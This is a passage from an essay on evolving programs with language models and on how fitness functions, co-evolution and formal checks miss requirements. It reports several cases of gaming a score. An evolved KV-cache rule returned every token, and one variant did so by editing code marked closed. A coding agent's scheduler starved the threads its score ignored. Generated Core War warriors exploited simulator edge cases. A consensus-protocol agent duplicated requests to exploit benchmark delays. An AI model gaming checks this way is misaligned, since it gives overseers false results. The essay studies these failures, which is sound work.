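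The original gains were real on the evaluator's workloads. The transaction schedules were shorter, and someone who runs only similar workloads would benefit. But the score did not penalise the extra time and memory the program needed on other workloads, and most of the gain disappeared once the search had to avoid this extra use. AdaEvolve's reported scores were 12 to 60 per cent above the best human-designed programs on four such tasks. A buyer would need to know how much of a gain like that remains on a different workload.

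However, the penalty is also very strict. A placement rule that beats the original on 999 workloads and loses slightly on one has a weakness by this definition. The original can never do worse than itself, so these penalties strongly favour programs that stay close to it, and the placement program ended with exactly the original's score. A company that recalculates its placements once a day might accept a slower program. It could keep the gain by setting a time limit based on its needs instead of requiring the evolved program to match the original's speed on every workload.

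The load balancer's result suggests that robustness and a high score need not conflict. Its batches were a flawed shortcut, and a workload that exposed the flaw may have led the language model to a better method. The higher score could also be luck, because searches of this kind vary from run to run. AIChilles both guided the search and tested the final programs, so a program could have overfitted to the kinds of workload that AIChilles tends to generate. Only a separate tester could rule that out.

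Zhou and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram, who acknowledged that a stronger search may exploit a score more aggressively if the evaluator rewards nothing else. Another response is to improve the evaluator while the search is running. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026) does this for a program that chooses database indexes, lookup structures that speed up queries. It finds where the evaluator's estimates differ from the performance of the whole system and corrects them as the program evolves. The resulting program reduced query times by up to 6.3 per cent compared with the best earlier method, and chose its indexes 2.2 times faster. This suggests that a more faithful evaluator does not have to eliminate the gains, although it doesn't show that the program would survive a deliberate search for weaknesses.

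### Caching rules on new data

Linux keeps recently used parts of files in memory, in the page cache. When the cache is full, an eviction rule chooses what to remove. The standard rule approximates "least recently used", which removes whatever has gone unused longest. Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026), in *Polymorph*, used OpenEvolve to write new eviction rules and ran them in a live Linux kernel. Each rule had to pass the kernel's automatic safety check. Its score was the average speed, over four minutes, of a database replaying recorded Twitter traffic.

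The evolved rules were heavily overfitted. They contained fixed numbers that seemed to suit the stretch of traffic used in the search. Even on that stretch, they beat the best of three ready-made alternatives on only one of the Twitter data sets.

The researchers also had a coding agent write rules in a similar loop. They gave it details of the traffic as well as the score, and told it to avoid overfitting. They tested the rules from both methods on 25 minutes of later traffic. The best AI-written rule was 2.9 per cent faster than the standard Linux rule on average, while LHD, a published human-designed rule, was 4.2 per cent faster. The kernel's safety check had accepted all of these rules, but it only ensures that a rule can run safely, so a rule that evicts the wrong data can still pass.

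Sysman and colleagues were promoting their own alternative, in which an agent writes one adjustable rule and ordinary software tunes it while the system runs. Their alternative gained 8.4 per cent on the same later traffic. Their OpenEvolve searches used short samples, and a search with more varied traffic might have done better.

Some developers want a close fit to one workload. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *AgentServeSim*, evolved rules for a system that runs AI agents, and describe them as specific to one deployment by design. This is reasonable while the workload stays the same. For changing workloads, *Autopoiesis* (2026) repeats the search whenever it receives a new snapshot of the system's recent activity, starting from the best programs of the previous search. The system can still receive a workload that no snapshot contained, and the current rule has to handle it until the next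 search finishes.

### The rule that evicted nothing

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for a different cache. This cache holds the data a language model stores about every token (a word or part of a word) while it answers a prompt. For long prompts, this data can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction rule scores the tokens and keeps the data for only the highest-scoring ones. The evaluator ran the model on tasks based on long texts and scored its answers.

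Two of the evolved rules scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88 per cent of the tokens, almost the same as the model's 95.7 with all the tokens available. The researchers thought this was suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the rules had kept and found that neither rule had discarded any.

The cause was a missing fragment of code. To select the k best tokens, the original program reorders the list of all tokens so that the best k come last, and then takes the last k. The search had produced variants that reorder the list but return all of it:

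```
original:  return reordered_list[-k:]
evolved:   return reordered_list
```

The surrounding program relied on the rule to return the right number of tokens, and the evaluator did not check the length of the list during the search. It therefore rewarded the rules for good answers even though they had saved no memory. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing fragment, one rule scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while the best human-designed rule in the comparison scored 70.6. They also changed the evaluator to check the number of tokens at every stage. It now rejects a list of the wrong length as invalid and gives that variant no quality score.

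The same deletion appeared in a longer search. After 1,073 rounds, the best program had an honest score of 90.7. By round 1,264, a variant that kept every token had overtaken it with a score of 95.6. This time the deletion was in a part of the program that comments marked as closed to editing. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention these markers, and the software did not reject edits outside them.

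A rule like this could cause trouble for other software if it went into use, because a GPU that serves several users has to share its memory between their requests. A request that should keep 12 per cent of its data but keeps all of it takes about eight times its share, leaving less for the others. Its answers would be excellent, so a test of the answers alone would not reveal the problem. Poudel and colleagues caught the rules before they could cause this problem. Comparing peak memory with that of the original program, as AIChilles does, should also have exposed them.

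The researchers' main result carried over to new conditions. They evolved a rule called FRC on one language model with prompts of 4,096 tokens. Without further changes, it beat the other rules they tested on a second model and on prompts twice as long, in every setting that discarded at least 75 per cent of the tokens. The evolutionary search had little opportunity to overfit the rule, because people had chosen its three ingredients and the search only adjusted their weights, which raised the score from about 91.2 to 91.4. However, on a test of understanding long documents, FRC scored 0.187 and a simpler rule scored 0.264.

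### What happens to the other programs

Zhou and colleagues varied the inputs but ran each program by itself. They warn that the evolved transaction scheduler could take memory that its database needs, and that a slow placement program could return its answer after demand has changed. Both effects are plausible, but the study measured neither.

Sysman and colleagues measured what happens when programs share processors. They ran a database under several scheduling policies, none of them evolved, and recorded the time within which 99 per cent of requests finished. They tested the database both alone and sharing the processors with 11 batch threads, which do long computations in the background.

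| Scheduling policy | Database alone | Database with batch threads |
|---|---|---|
| Linux default | 8.9 ms | 17.9 ms |
| Long turns, no queue-jumping | 2.81 ms | 4,437 ms |
| Short turns, newly woken threads may go first | 2.76 ms | 4.3 ms |

An evaluator that tested the database alone would score the last two policies almost equally, and both well ahead of the Linux default. With batch threads present, one is about a thousand times slower than the other. Under the slower policy, the database's threads do a little work, sleep, and then wait behind batch threads that each run for up to 20 milliseconds.

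In the same study, an AI coding agent wrote a scheduler by repeatedly revising the code and checking its score. The code was not evolved, but the score played the same role as a fitness function. One of the four test workloads had 11 batch threads and 44 threads that compute briefly and then sleep, and only the work done by the batch threads counted. The agent's scheduler increased that work by nearly stopping the other 44 threads.

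Linux unloads a custom scheduler if it leaves waiting threads stalled, but the agent's scheduler evidently let them run just often enough to avoid this. It also made a real improvement on the workload that combined a database with batch threads. There, it identified tasks by what had woken them and cut the database's delays to less than half of those under Sysman and colleagues' own scheduler. Its overall score combined this improvement with the gain from starving threads. Across the four workloads, it was 3.95 times better than the Linux default, compared with 3.08 times for the researchers' scheduler. On two workloads that were not used during its development, it scored 2.16, against 2.19 for the researchers' scheduler.

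Adding the progress of the 44 threads to the score would fix this particular omission. To do the same for a real machine, someone would have to know which other threads are present and how much delay each can tolerate.

Evolved rules can also affect each other when they control different parts of the same system. Rajib and colleagues evolved one rule that decides how long to keep an agent's data in memory and another that decides which agent runs next. In a simulator, the first reduced average completion time by 0.5 per cent and the second by 2.8 per cent. They evolved the rules separately and did not report a result for the two together.

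Tests of human-designed rules suggest that the combined effect of a scheduler and a memory rule could differ from the sum of their separate effects. Under a first-come, first-served scheduler, a memory rule that keeps data for less time when memory is nearly full made completion times 0.4 per cent longer. But the same rule helped when used with a scheduler that favours agents that have used less computing time. That scheduler shortened completion times by 3.9 per cent on its own and by 5.0 per cent with the memory rule.

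In *MuEvo*, Lv, Lu and colleagues (2026) used three search methods to evolve several short routines separately, then combined them in a solver that calls such routines to improve a solution step by step. One of the solver's tasks is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. On medium-sized problems, the solver's tours with human-written routines were on average 5.8 per cent longer than the best known ones. With the separately evolved routines, the tours were about 16 per cent longer for two of the search methods and 6.0 per cent longer for the third.

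Lv and colleagues suggest that the routines no longer suited each other. Overfitting to small problems may also have contributed, since one of the two worst combinations beat the human-written routines on the smallest set of problems. In a delivery-routing task, all three methods produced combinations that beat the human-written routines on every data set.

The solver calls its routines one at a time, so these results involve no race conditions or competition for processors. But each routine's effect still depended on the others. One new version of a routine made tours slightly longer when combined with the original versions of the other routines, but slightly shorter when combined with their evolved versions. When Lv and colleagues scored each new routine inside complete sets of routines during the search, the tours on medium-sized problems were only 3.7 per cent longer than the best known.

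## Does evolving code in the presence of other programs solve the problem?

The biologist Thomas Ray points out in *Coevolution* (1996) that in most evolutionary searches, each variant interacts only with the fitness function, and perhaps with some test data, but not with the rest of the population. One proposed remedy is to let the surroundings evolve too, so that they supply tests nobody thought to write. In co-evolution, two or more populations evolve at once, and the members of each get their scores from encounters with members of the others.

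### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used co-evolution to look for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each comparison names two positions in a list and swaps the items there if they are in the wrong order. Three comparisons are enough for three items:

```
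compare positions 1 and 2
compare positions 2 and 3
compare positions 1 and 2
```

A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list, so the eight possible three-item lists of 0s and 1s test this network completely. Without its last comparison, the network still sorts seven of them and fails only on 1, 1, 0. Testing it on one of the eight at random would therefore have a one in eight chance of exposing the fault.

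Hillis evolved networks that sort lists of 16 items. People had shortened the best known network for this task from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis used a population of 65,536 networks, ran it for up to 5,000 generations, and started every network with the 32 comparisons that begin most of the best known networks. A network's score was the share of a random sample of lists that it sorted. The best evolved network had 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle on a reasonable network and stop improving. The tests were also wasteful, because after a few generations almost every network could sort most of the lists.

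He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them a nearby network failed to sort. Lists that every network could sort died out, so each network needed only a few tests per generation. If many networks shared a fault, lists that exposed it spread, and the faulty networks lost their advantage. With parasites, the search found a network of 61 comparisons, one more than the record low, and it did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations.

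The parasites improved the search but added nothing to the requirement. Hillis wanted networks that sort, and he could have checked any of them completely with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists. A comparison can only leave two items alone or swap them, so no network could lose items, whereas GenProg's sorting program returned an empty list. "The output is in order" was therefore a complete statement of correct output even without the parasites. The parasites were also only data, and no other program ran beside the networks or changed a list while they were sorting it.

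Hillis extrapolated from experiments with sorting and expected the same method to work for flight software. He told Kevin Kelly that he would rather fly on software that had evolved among "thousands of full-time adversaries" than on software he had written himself.

In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis said he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but could not explain why they sorted. That hardly matters for a 16-item network, because 65,536 tests are enough to show whether it always sorts correctly. But nobody can test code in every situation an aircraft might meet, and an engineer who cannot explain the code cannot make up for the missing tests by reading it.

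### Programs without a task

Ray went further and used no written fitness function. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs share a memory of 60,000 instructions and take turns on the processor. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The simulator occasionally flipped a bit, so some copies differed from their parents. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the simulator began to delete programs, starting with the oldest and those that had caused the most errors. The only standard of success was how many copies a program left.

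A Tierra program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run other programs' instructions. To call a routine, it gives a short pattern instead of an address. The simulator looks for the nearest matching pattern within a few hundred instructions, even if that match is in another program.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind began with a single flipped bit. The original program measures its own length by finding a marker at its end, and the flipped bit turned a different marker, near the middle, into a copy of the end marker. The program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. The shorter program lacked the routine that does the copying, but when it called this routine, the simulator found a match in a neighbouring program and ran the neighbour's routine instead.

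What the 45 instructions do depends on the program next to them:

| Neighbour | Effect of running the same 45 instructions |
|---|---|
| No copying routine within reach | The call fails, and the program makes no copies |
| The original 80-instruction program | The program copies itself using the neighbour's routine |
| A resistant 79-instruction program | The program makes some copies, but its line soon dies out |
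| A "hyper-parasite" | The program's processor time goes into copying the neighbour |

When a program calls a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyper-parasite's own location and size into the caller's processor and does not return to the caller. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray also found 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only when a similar program lay just before them in memory. Other programs, of 27 instructions, got between two of these and took over the processor as it passed from one to the other.

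Whether the 45-instruction program copies itself therefore depends on the code around it. An accurate specification would have to say that the program copies itself if a routine marked with a certain pattern is within reach and returns control when it finishes. Like Jones's rely-conditions, this is an assumption about the environment, but it covers the neighbours' code as well as their effect on shared data. An evaluator that ran the program alone would give it the lowest possible score, although it outcompeted the original program wherever there were enough originals to depend on. When the originals became scarce, most of the parasites could no longer reach a copying routine and died off, and the originals recovered.

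Evolution in Tierra also made programs more efficient. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the smallest self-copying program shrank from 80 instructions to 22, and the number of processor steps needed to make a copy fell from 839 to 146. Another program evolved a way to double its share of processor time. This was an advantage in Tierra, though the owner of a shared computer would probably call it a fault.

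Ray acknowledges that the evolved programs "do no useful work". He proposed inserting pieces of application code into them and selecting for better versions, but somebody would have to score those versions, which again requires a fitness function. His 1991 paper also quotes the researcher Cariani's warning that systems which evolve their own criteria would not serve people's purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours.

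### Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs share memory as they do in Tierra, but the last one running wins. The programs, called warriors, run in one circular memory of 8,000 cells, and the simulator executes one instruction from each in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, and it can stop an opponent's process by placing a certain instruction where that process is about to run.

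Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and alter warriors of up to 100 instructions. In a battle of N warriors that lasts T steps, the fitness of warrior i is

fitnessᵢ = Σₜ (N / T) · aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ aⱼ(t),

where aᵢ(t) is 1 if warrior i is still running at step t and 0 if it is not. The warriors that are still running thus share each step's points equally. If two warriors fight and one stops halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. If both last to the end, each scores 1. The evaluator averaged the scores over 20 battles with different random starting positions.

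The researchers first evolved warriors against fixed opponents, running a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of the 294, 283 (96.3 per cent) lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But on average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of them. This is overfitting to a neighbour, since each search found a program that did well beside its own opponent, but most of these programs did badly beside the others.

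In the second experiment, each of 96 runs began with one human-written warrior as the opponent. In each round, the search evolved a warrior to beat all the current opponents in the same memory, and the winner then joined them. Kumar and colleagues then tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors that the search had not used as opponents. The average share of these that the winners beat or tied with rose from round to round. One warrior that the researchers chose as an example beat 80.13 per cent and beat or tied with 84.54 per cent.

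The 84.54 per cent belongs to a single strong warrior, while the 27.9 per cent is an average over many, so the two should not be compared directly. The rise in the average is better evidence, and it occurred whether the search used only the latest opponent or a longer history. Evolving against a growing set of opponents produced programs that coped better with unfamiliar ones. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, adds that the method achieves this without optimising directly against a large set of human-written warriors.

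Later opponents added fewer new tests, however, because they behaved more like earlier ones. The winners' results against the human-written set changed less and less from one round to the next. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this, because each new opponent is a smaller part of a larger set. Separate runs also became more similar in behaviour, although their code remained just as varied. The researchers compare this to evolution producing eyes several times.

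### What the opponents cannot reveal

An opponent can expose only the faults it can trigger. Hillis's parasites could present lists that were hard to sort, but could not change a list during the sort. Core War opponents can overwrite memory, which makes them much closer to hostile programs running alongside the evolved code. But the simulator runs the warriors in strict rotation, so each set of starting positions produces only one interleaving. A warrior can therefore beat every opponent in the collection and still contain a fault that appears only when one thread runs ahead of another. To expose such a fault, the evaluator would also have to vary the order of turns, as the scheduling tools of Burckhardt and Musuvathi do.

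Hostile opponents also test only what a program can withstand, which corresponds to Jones's rely-condition. The score does not limit what the program does to them, and Core War in fact rewards a warrior for stopping its neighbours. Most software has to leave its neighbours working, but a search that rewards survival alone can favour code that breaks them.

Evolving code against opponents also does not stop it from exploiting flaws in the evaluator. Kumar and colleagues had to modify the simulator because some of the generated warriors exploited its edge cases, for example by making numbers grow exponentially to enormous sizes. Such a warrior might gain an advantage without playing the game any better. A person had to notice the problem and decide that it was against the rules.

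### Cycling and forgetting

Co-evolution can also fail to make progress on the task it is given. Suppose the search for the three-item sorting network allows only two comparisons. Network A compares positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3, and fails only on 1, 1, 0. Network B makes the same comparisons in the opposite order and fails only on 1, 0, 0. While A is common, the list 1, 1, 0 spreads among the parasites. B sorts that list, so B replaces A. The list 1, 0, 0 then spreads, and A returns. Selection rewards each replacement, but the networks never improve because each still fails on one list.

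*Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) compares this cycling to an endless game of rock-paper-scissors. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes it and several other failures. A population may specialise in beating some opponents and neglect the rest, or lose an ability once the opponents that required it have gone. Its opponents may also be so weak that there is no pressure to change, or so strong that every variant loses and there is no basis for selecting between them. Experiments with sorting networks in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggest that making the opponents, called parasites, less virulent can help with this last problem.

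The usual remedy for cycling is to keep testing against old opponents. If the parasites in the example always included both 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, neither network could get full marks, showing that two comparisons are not enough. Kumar and colleagues counted the cases in which warrior a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a. These cases fell by 77 per cent when each new warrior had to face the winners of up to ten earlier rounds instead of only the last one.

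A program's score in co-evolution is also harder to interpret, because it changes with the opponents. A rising score may mean that the program has improved or that the opponents have become worse. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* noted in 2019 that a lasting arms race is only one possible outcome, and that earlier experiments had not shown long-term progress overall. For both Hillis and Kumar and colleagues, the evidence of progress came from a standard outside the co-evolving populations. Hillis could count the comparisons in his networks and test the networks on every list of 0s and 1s, while Kumar and colleagues had a collection of warriors that people had written over the years.

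### Searching for breaches of a requirement

A defender of the idea could reply that the opponents could earn their scores by finding cases where a program breaks a stated requirement, instead of by competing for survival. Hillis's parasites already worked this way, and AIChilles does something similar by searching for workloads on which an evolved program does worse than its original.

Arcuri and Yao (2007) developed the idea for general programs in *Coevolving programs and unit tests from their specification*. The user writes a formal specification in logic. One population contains programs, and the other contains tests derived from the specification. Programs score by passing tests, and tests score by making programs fail. The following year, in *A Novel Co-Evolutionary Approach to Automatic Software Bug Fixing*, they applied the method to existing code. The user supplies only a faulty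 program and its specification. In preliminary experiments, the search repaired bugs in a sorting algorithm.

Evolving the tests alongside the code improves on a fixed set of tests. The incorrect median patch that GenProg found, for example, passed all six of its tests but failed on the input 6, 2, 8. A population of tests rewarded for exposing wrong medians would probably have produced such a case quickly, and the patch would have lost its perfect score. The person who commissions the code still has to define a median, but does not have to guess which numbers will expose a mistake.

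However, evolving the tests can only find new inputs, not missing requirements. If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a variant that always returns an empty list will pass every test, however long the tests evolve. Once such variants fill the population, every test scores zero, so selection has no basis for favouring one test over another. The person running the search sees a program that has passed every test, which looks like strong evidence that it works.

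The same would be true of Hillis's aircraft. Parasites that score by causing aircraft crashes would favour software that avoids them. But if the software kept the aircraft flying by using up its fuel reserve or entering closed airspace, parasites would gain nothing by exposing this until someone added fuel and airspace to the definition of failure. Some requirements are easy to add because they apply to almost any program, such as not crashing, hanging or accessing shared data without synchronisation. Most others depend on what the program is for.

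Evolving code alongside other programs could solve part of the problem. An evaluator could run each variant inside the complete system and lower its score whenever another program failed one of its own tests. This would catch some of the harm that testing the variant alone misses, and whoever writes the fitness function would not have to understand every other program. But people wrote those programs' tests too, usually to check the programs' own work. For instance, the tests for the web page that relied on a lock inside the visitor routine would detect a lost visitor only if the page's programmer had written one that counts visitors while two threads are running.

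## Can a formal specification serve as a complete fitness function?

Every evaluator described so far runs a program a limited number of times, even when its tests evolve. If people write the requirements in logic and the program is small enough, a computer can instead work out whether every possible run meets them. A fitness function based on this check covers every input and interleaving, but only for the requirements that people wrote down.

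### Examining every state

A model checker takes a finite model of a program, works through every state the model can reach, and looks for any behaviour that breaks a requirement. A state records how far each process has got in its code and the value of every variable. (A process here is a running series of instructions, much like a thread.)

Suppose two processes share a printer that only one may use at a time. Programmers call the code that uses the shared resource the critical section. Each process has a flag that the other can read, and a programmer is considering two versions:

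```
look first:                            raise first:
  wait until the other flag is down      raise own flag
  raise own flag                         wait until the other flag is down
  use the printer                        use the printer
  lower own flag                         lower own flag
```

In the look-first version, each process is always doing other work, waiting, about to raise its flag, or using the printer. Two processes make 16 combinations, and all are reachable, including the one in which both use the printer. Reaching that one takes six steps: each process starts waiting, then each sees the other's flag lowered, then each raises its own.

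In the raise-first version, each process can be in three situations, because its flag is already up while it waits. Of the nine combinations, only the one in which both processes use the printer is unreachable, so this version is safe. But in one of the other eight, both flags are up and each process waits for the other forever. Swapping two lines has replaced a safety fault with a liveness fault. A model checker finds either fault, however rarely it would occur in practice.

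### From verdicts to scores

A plain verdict of right or wrong gives evolution little to work with, since nearly all early variants are wrong. Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, describe a graded verdict. They evolved the code that two processes run before and after a critical section, and stated the requirements in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually":

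| Requirement | Type | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| The two processes are never in the critical section together | Safety | 1 |
| A process that has left the critical section eventually gets back to its other work | Liveness | 2 |
| If only one process wants to enter, it eventually does | Liveness | 3 |
| If both want to enter, at least one eventually does | Liveness | 4 |
| Every process that wants to enter eventually does | Liveness | 4 |

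The last requirement is stronger than the one above it and replaces it in the harder versions of the task. For each requirement, the model checker puts a variant on one of four levels:

1. No run meets the requirement.
2. Some runs meet it and others do not.
3. A run can break it only by passing up, infinitely often, a choice that would have led to meeting it.
4. Every run meets it.

The raise-first version would be on level 2 for "at least one eventually does", because once both flags are up, no later choice can make that happen. Level 3 is for variants that fail only if unlucky choices continue forever.

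The priorities prevent an obvious exploit. A variant that does nothing lets both processes into the critical section, so it meets every liveness requirement in the table. Katz and Peled therefore gave a variant no credit for liveness if it broke the safety requirement. They also subtracted a little for length, to discourage useless code.

Each search began with 150 random programs. In each of up to 2,000 rounds, it picked five programs, made 150 mutated copies, and chose five of the 155 to keep, favouring high scores. When the processes had three shared bits, many searches first arrived at a program in which process 1 lowers its flag whenever process 0's flag is up. The two never enter together and never deadlock, but process 1 can wait forever if process 0 always returns before process 1 looks. One such program scored 94.34. A mutation then added a line that stores the number of the departing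 process in the third bit. Nothing read that bit yet, so the extra line only lowered the score slightly. A later mutation changed the inner loop to read it:

```
A[me] = 1
while A[other] == 1:
    while A[2] == me:
        A[me] = 0
    A[me] = 1
critical section
A[2] = me
A[me] = 0
```

If both processes try to enter, the one that was inside most recently now lets the other go first. This program meets every requirement and scored 96.70, losing the remaining points for its length. It is very similar to Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution from the 1960s.

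Katz and Peled then allowed instructions that treat the two processes slightly differently. The search found two algorithms that they say may be considered simpler than Peterson's, another well-known solution. One has only one condition in its waiting loop, a comparison of two shared bits. The model checker treated that comparison as one indivisible step, so its result does not by itself apply to a processor that reads the bits one after the other.

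A difference between the model and the hardware can make Dekker's algorithm fail. On most current processors, the algorithm fails unless the programmer adds ordering instructions, because a core may read the other process's flag before its own raised flag is visible to other cores. In a model where every write takes effect immediately, these instructions do nothing. A score that penalises length would then reward leaving them out, much as GEVO's score rewarded deleting a barrier that the P100 did not need.

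### All inputs, but not all sizes

For short programs without loops, Katz and Peled replaced the model checker with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. One task was to compute the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, without ever producing a number too large for the computer to store. The first variant added the numbers and halved the sum. The solver rejected it with a pair of large numbers whose sum did not fit. The next halved each number and added the halves, which gives 3 instead of 4 for the inputs 3 and 5, because it rounds down twice. A third variant passed:

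```
R = X and Y
T = X xor Y
T = T >> 1
R = R + T
```

The first line keeps the binary digits that X and Y have in common. These count twice in the sum, so they count once in the average. The next two lines halve the value of the digits that appear in only one of the numbers. The solver's answer covers every pair of 32-bit inputs, which would be too many to test. For a function like this, a formal specification can state everything anyone wants from the output.

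Many concurrent programs have to work for any number of processes. A model checker can examine a program with two processes, then three, then four, but no general procedure can decide whether every such program is correct for all numbers of processes. Katz and Peled cite a 1986 proof of this by Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen. In the proof, n processes together simulate the first n steps of another program, and the requirement is that the simulated program never finishes. This holds for every n only if that program runs forever, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs. Particular cases can still be proved. For some kinds of system, people have worked out a size such that a program correct up to that size is correct at every size.

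Katz and Peled dealt with this by accepting a program once it had passed for many sizes, which they call strong evidence of correctness but not a guarantee. They stored every configuration on which some variant had failed and checked later variants against all of them. This is co-evolution again, except that the model checker examines every interleaving of each configuration instead of running it once.

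The method was applied to α-core, a published protocol that lets several processes agree to take part in a joint action. One search evolved arrangements of processes until it found one in which the protocol failed. Another then evolved the protocol and changed one condition. The original reduced a counter whenever it was above zero, and the repaired version does so only for messages from certain senders. The repair is correct for the arrangements in the collection, but this does not show that it is correct for all others.

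### A search for a faster consensus protocol

A proof can cover any number of processes if a person or a program can find it. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues made such a proof the last stage of an automated search in *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026).

Many online services keep copies of their data on several machines, called replicas, so that they keep running if some of the machines crash. If one replica carries out "set x to 1" before "set x to 2" and another does the reverse, their copies differ. A consensus protocol is a set of rules for getting the replicas to agree. Burgelin and colleagues required their protocols to be linearizable, which means users must see only responses that a single machine could have given while executing the commands one at a time. If one command finishes before another begins, the single machine must execute them in that order. For example, once one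 read has returned 7, a later read cannot return an older value.

Rewarding speed works against this requirement. Protocols usually treat a write as complete when a majority of replicas have accepted it. Any two majorities of five replicas share at least one member, so every later majority includes a replica that has the write. Waiting for only two replicas would be faster, but a later majority might include neither, and the write would be lost. Earlier AI searches in systems research mostly avoided this problem because they involved policies for which every output is legal.

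As a baseline, Burgelin and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex coding agent the code for SwiftPaxos, a fast existing protocol, and asked it for 20 rounds of improvement. They specified in the prompt that the protocol must tolerate the crash of any minority of the replicas. But the rule for promoting a new version was based only on latency, the time from a request to its reply. Either the mean latency or the tail latency (the time within which 99 per cent of requests finish) had to improve by at least 1 per cent, and the other could worsen by at most 0.2 per cent.

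The gains were small and came early. The best version had a mean latency of 179.87 milliseconds, compared with 196.16 for SwiftPaxos. The researchers also found that candidates from rounds 3 to 14 could stop serving users even when a majority of replicas had survived, because of faults in supporting code such as the code that registers clients or reconnects replicas. Such a protocol exists to survive crashes, and the prompt included this requirement, but it was not part of the score.

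The researchers' own system, AI-GREEMENT, gave the same agent notes on 22 papers about consensus, a program skeleton with the supporting code already written, and three stages of checks. A benchmark first measured latency on an emulated worldwide network. Candidates that were fast enough then faced crash tests, in which the evaluator stopped replicas until only a bare majority remained, and throughput had to return to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Finally, the agent had to prove in Lean that the protocol was linearizable. Lean is a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

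The agent dropped 10 of its 20 ideas before building them. It wrote a proof only for the final version, yet that proof accounted for 91 per cent of all the text the model processed. The whole process took about 24 hours and cost roughly $199. At that price, a proof for each of the thousands of variants in an ordinary evolutionary search would be expensive.

An agent ran this search, which was not classical evolution. Each round started from an earlier protocol, changed it and measured the result, but there was no population, and the agent used its notes to choose which protocol to build on. As the researchers say, the comparison with the baseline is not controlled, because the baseline agent lacked the protocols that the final design draws on most.

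The final protocol, A-GREEMENT, lets nearby replicas answer reads by themselves. On a load in which half of the requests were writes, it had these latencies in milliseconds, averaged over six networks of 5 or 9 replicas:

| | SwiftPaxos | Bodega | A-GREEMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, reads | 115.0 | 77.2 | 56.5 |
| Mean, writes | 115.2 | 212.6 | 145.4 |
| Mean, all requests | 115.1 | 144.9 | 101.0 |
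| Tail, all requests | 163.7 | 262.8 | 186.3 |

On the write-heavy load, mean latency is 12.2 per cent lower than with SwiftPaxos, the best alternative, but tail latency is 13.8 per cent higher and writes take about a quarter longer. On a load with 5 per cent writes, mean latency is 33.3 per cent lower than with Bodega, the best alternative for that load. No proof can decide whether the write-heavy result is an improvement, because that depends on how much the slowest requests matter to the user.

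### What the proof left out

The Lean proof covers only safety. It shows that A-GREEMENT never gives inconsistent answers, but a protocol that never answers is also consistent. The failures in rounds 3 to 14 of the baseline run were failures to keep going, so such a proof would not have ruled them out. Only the crash tests checked for them, and those tests sampled a few dozen cases.

The proof is also about a model of the protocol. About 98,000 lines of Lean support the proof, while the program that replicas run is 8,300 lines of Go. A human expert checked that the program matches the model. The protocol's design assumes that the replicas' clocks run at nearly the same rate and that a crashed replica never restarts, though an operator could restart one.

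One exploit would have passed any proof of safety. The benchmark delayed each message by a separate random amount, so the agent sent every request twice over two connections to the same machine and used whichever copy arrived first. On a real network, two messages sent together to the same place rarely arrive out of order, so the trick would gain almost nothing. The researchers had set aside test networks and told the agent that they existed, but those networks delayed messages in the same way. A person found the trick by reading the code and removed it.

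The formal work did help find flaws in published designs. While building models of existing protocols, the agent found four. Two are in EPaxos Revisited, which saves time by skipping commands that seem to belong later in the order. In one case, it relies on information that can still change. In the other, skipping a command also hides an earlier one that the skipped command depends on. Both flaws can lead two replicas to carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders.

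The other two flaws are in Bodega. An optional shortcut lets a replica return a new value before the leader has committed it, so one read can return 7 and the next, at the leader, can return nothing. One of the researchers already knew of this flaw, but the agent found it without a hint. The last flaw is in Bodega's client program. Suppose a client sets x to 1 and the reply is late. Another client reads the 1 and sets x to 2. The first client gives up waiting and repeats its request under a new identifier, so x goes back to 1. The replicas agree on the order of all three writes. The result is wrong only if the repeated request counts as the same write, and that rule has to be in the specification.

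### Bugs in verified systems

The question of repeated requests had already come up nine years earlier, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16.

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
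| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| The proved protocols themselves | 0 |

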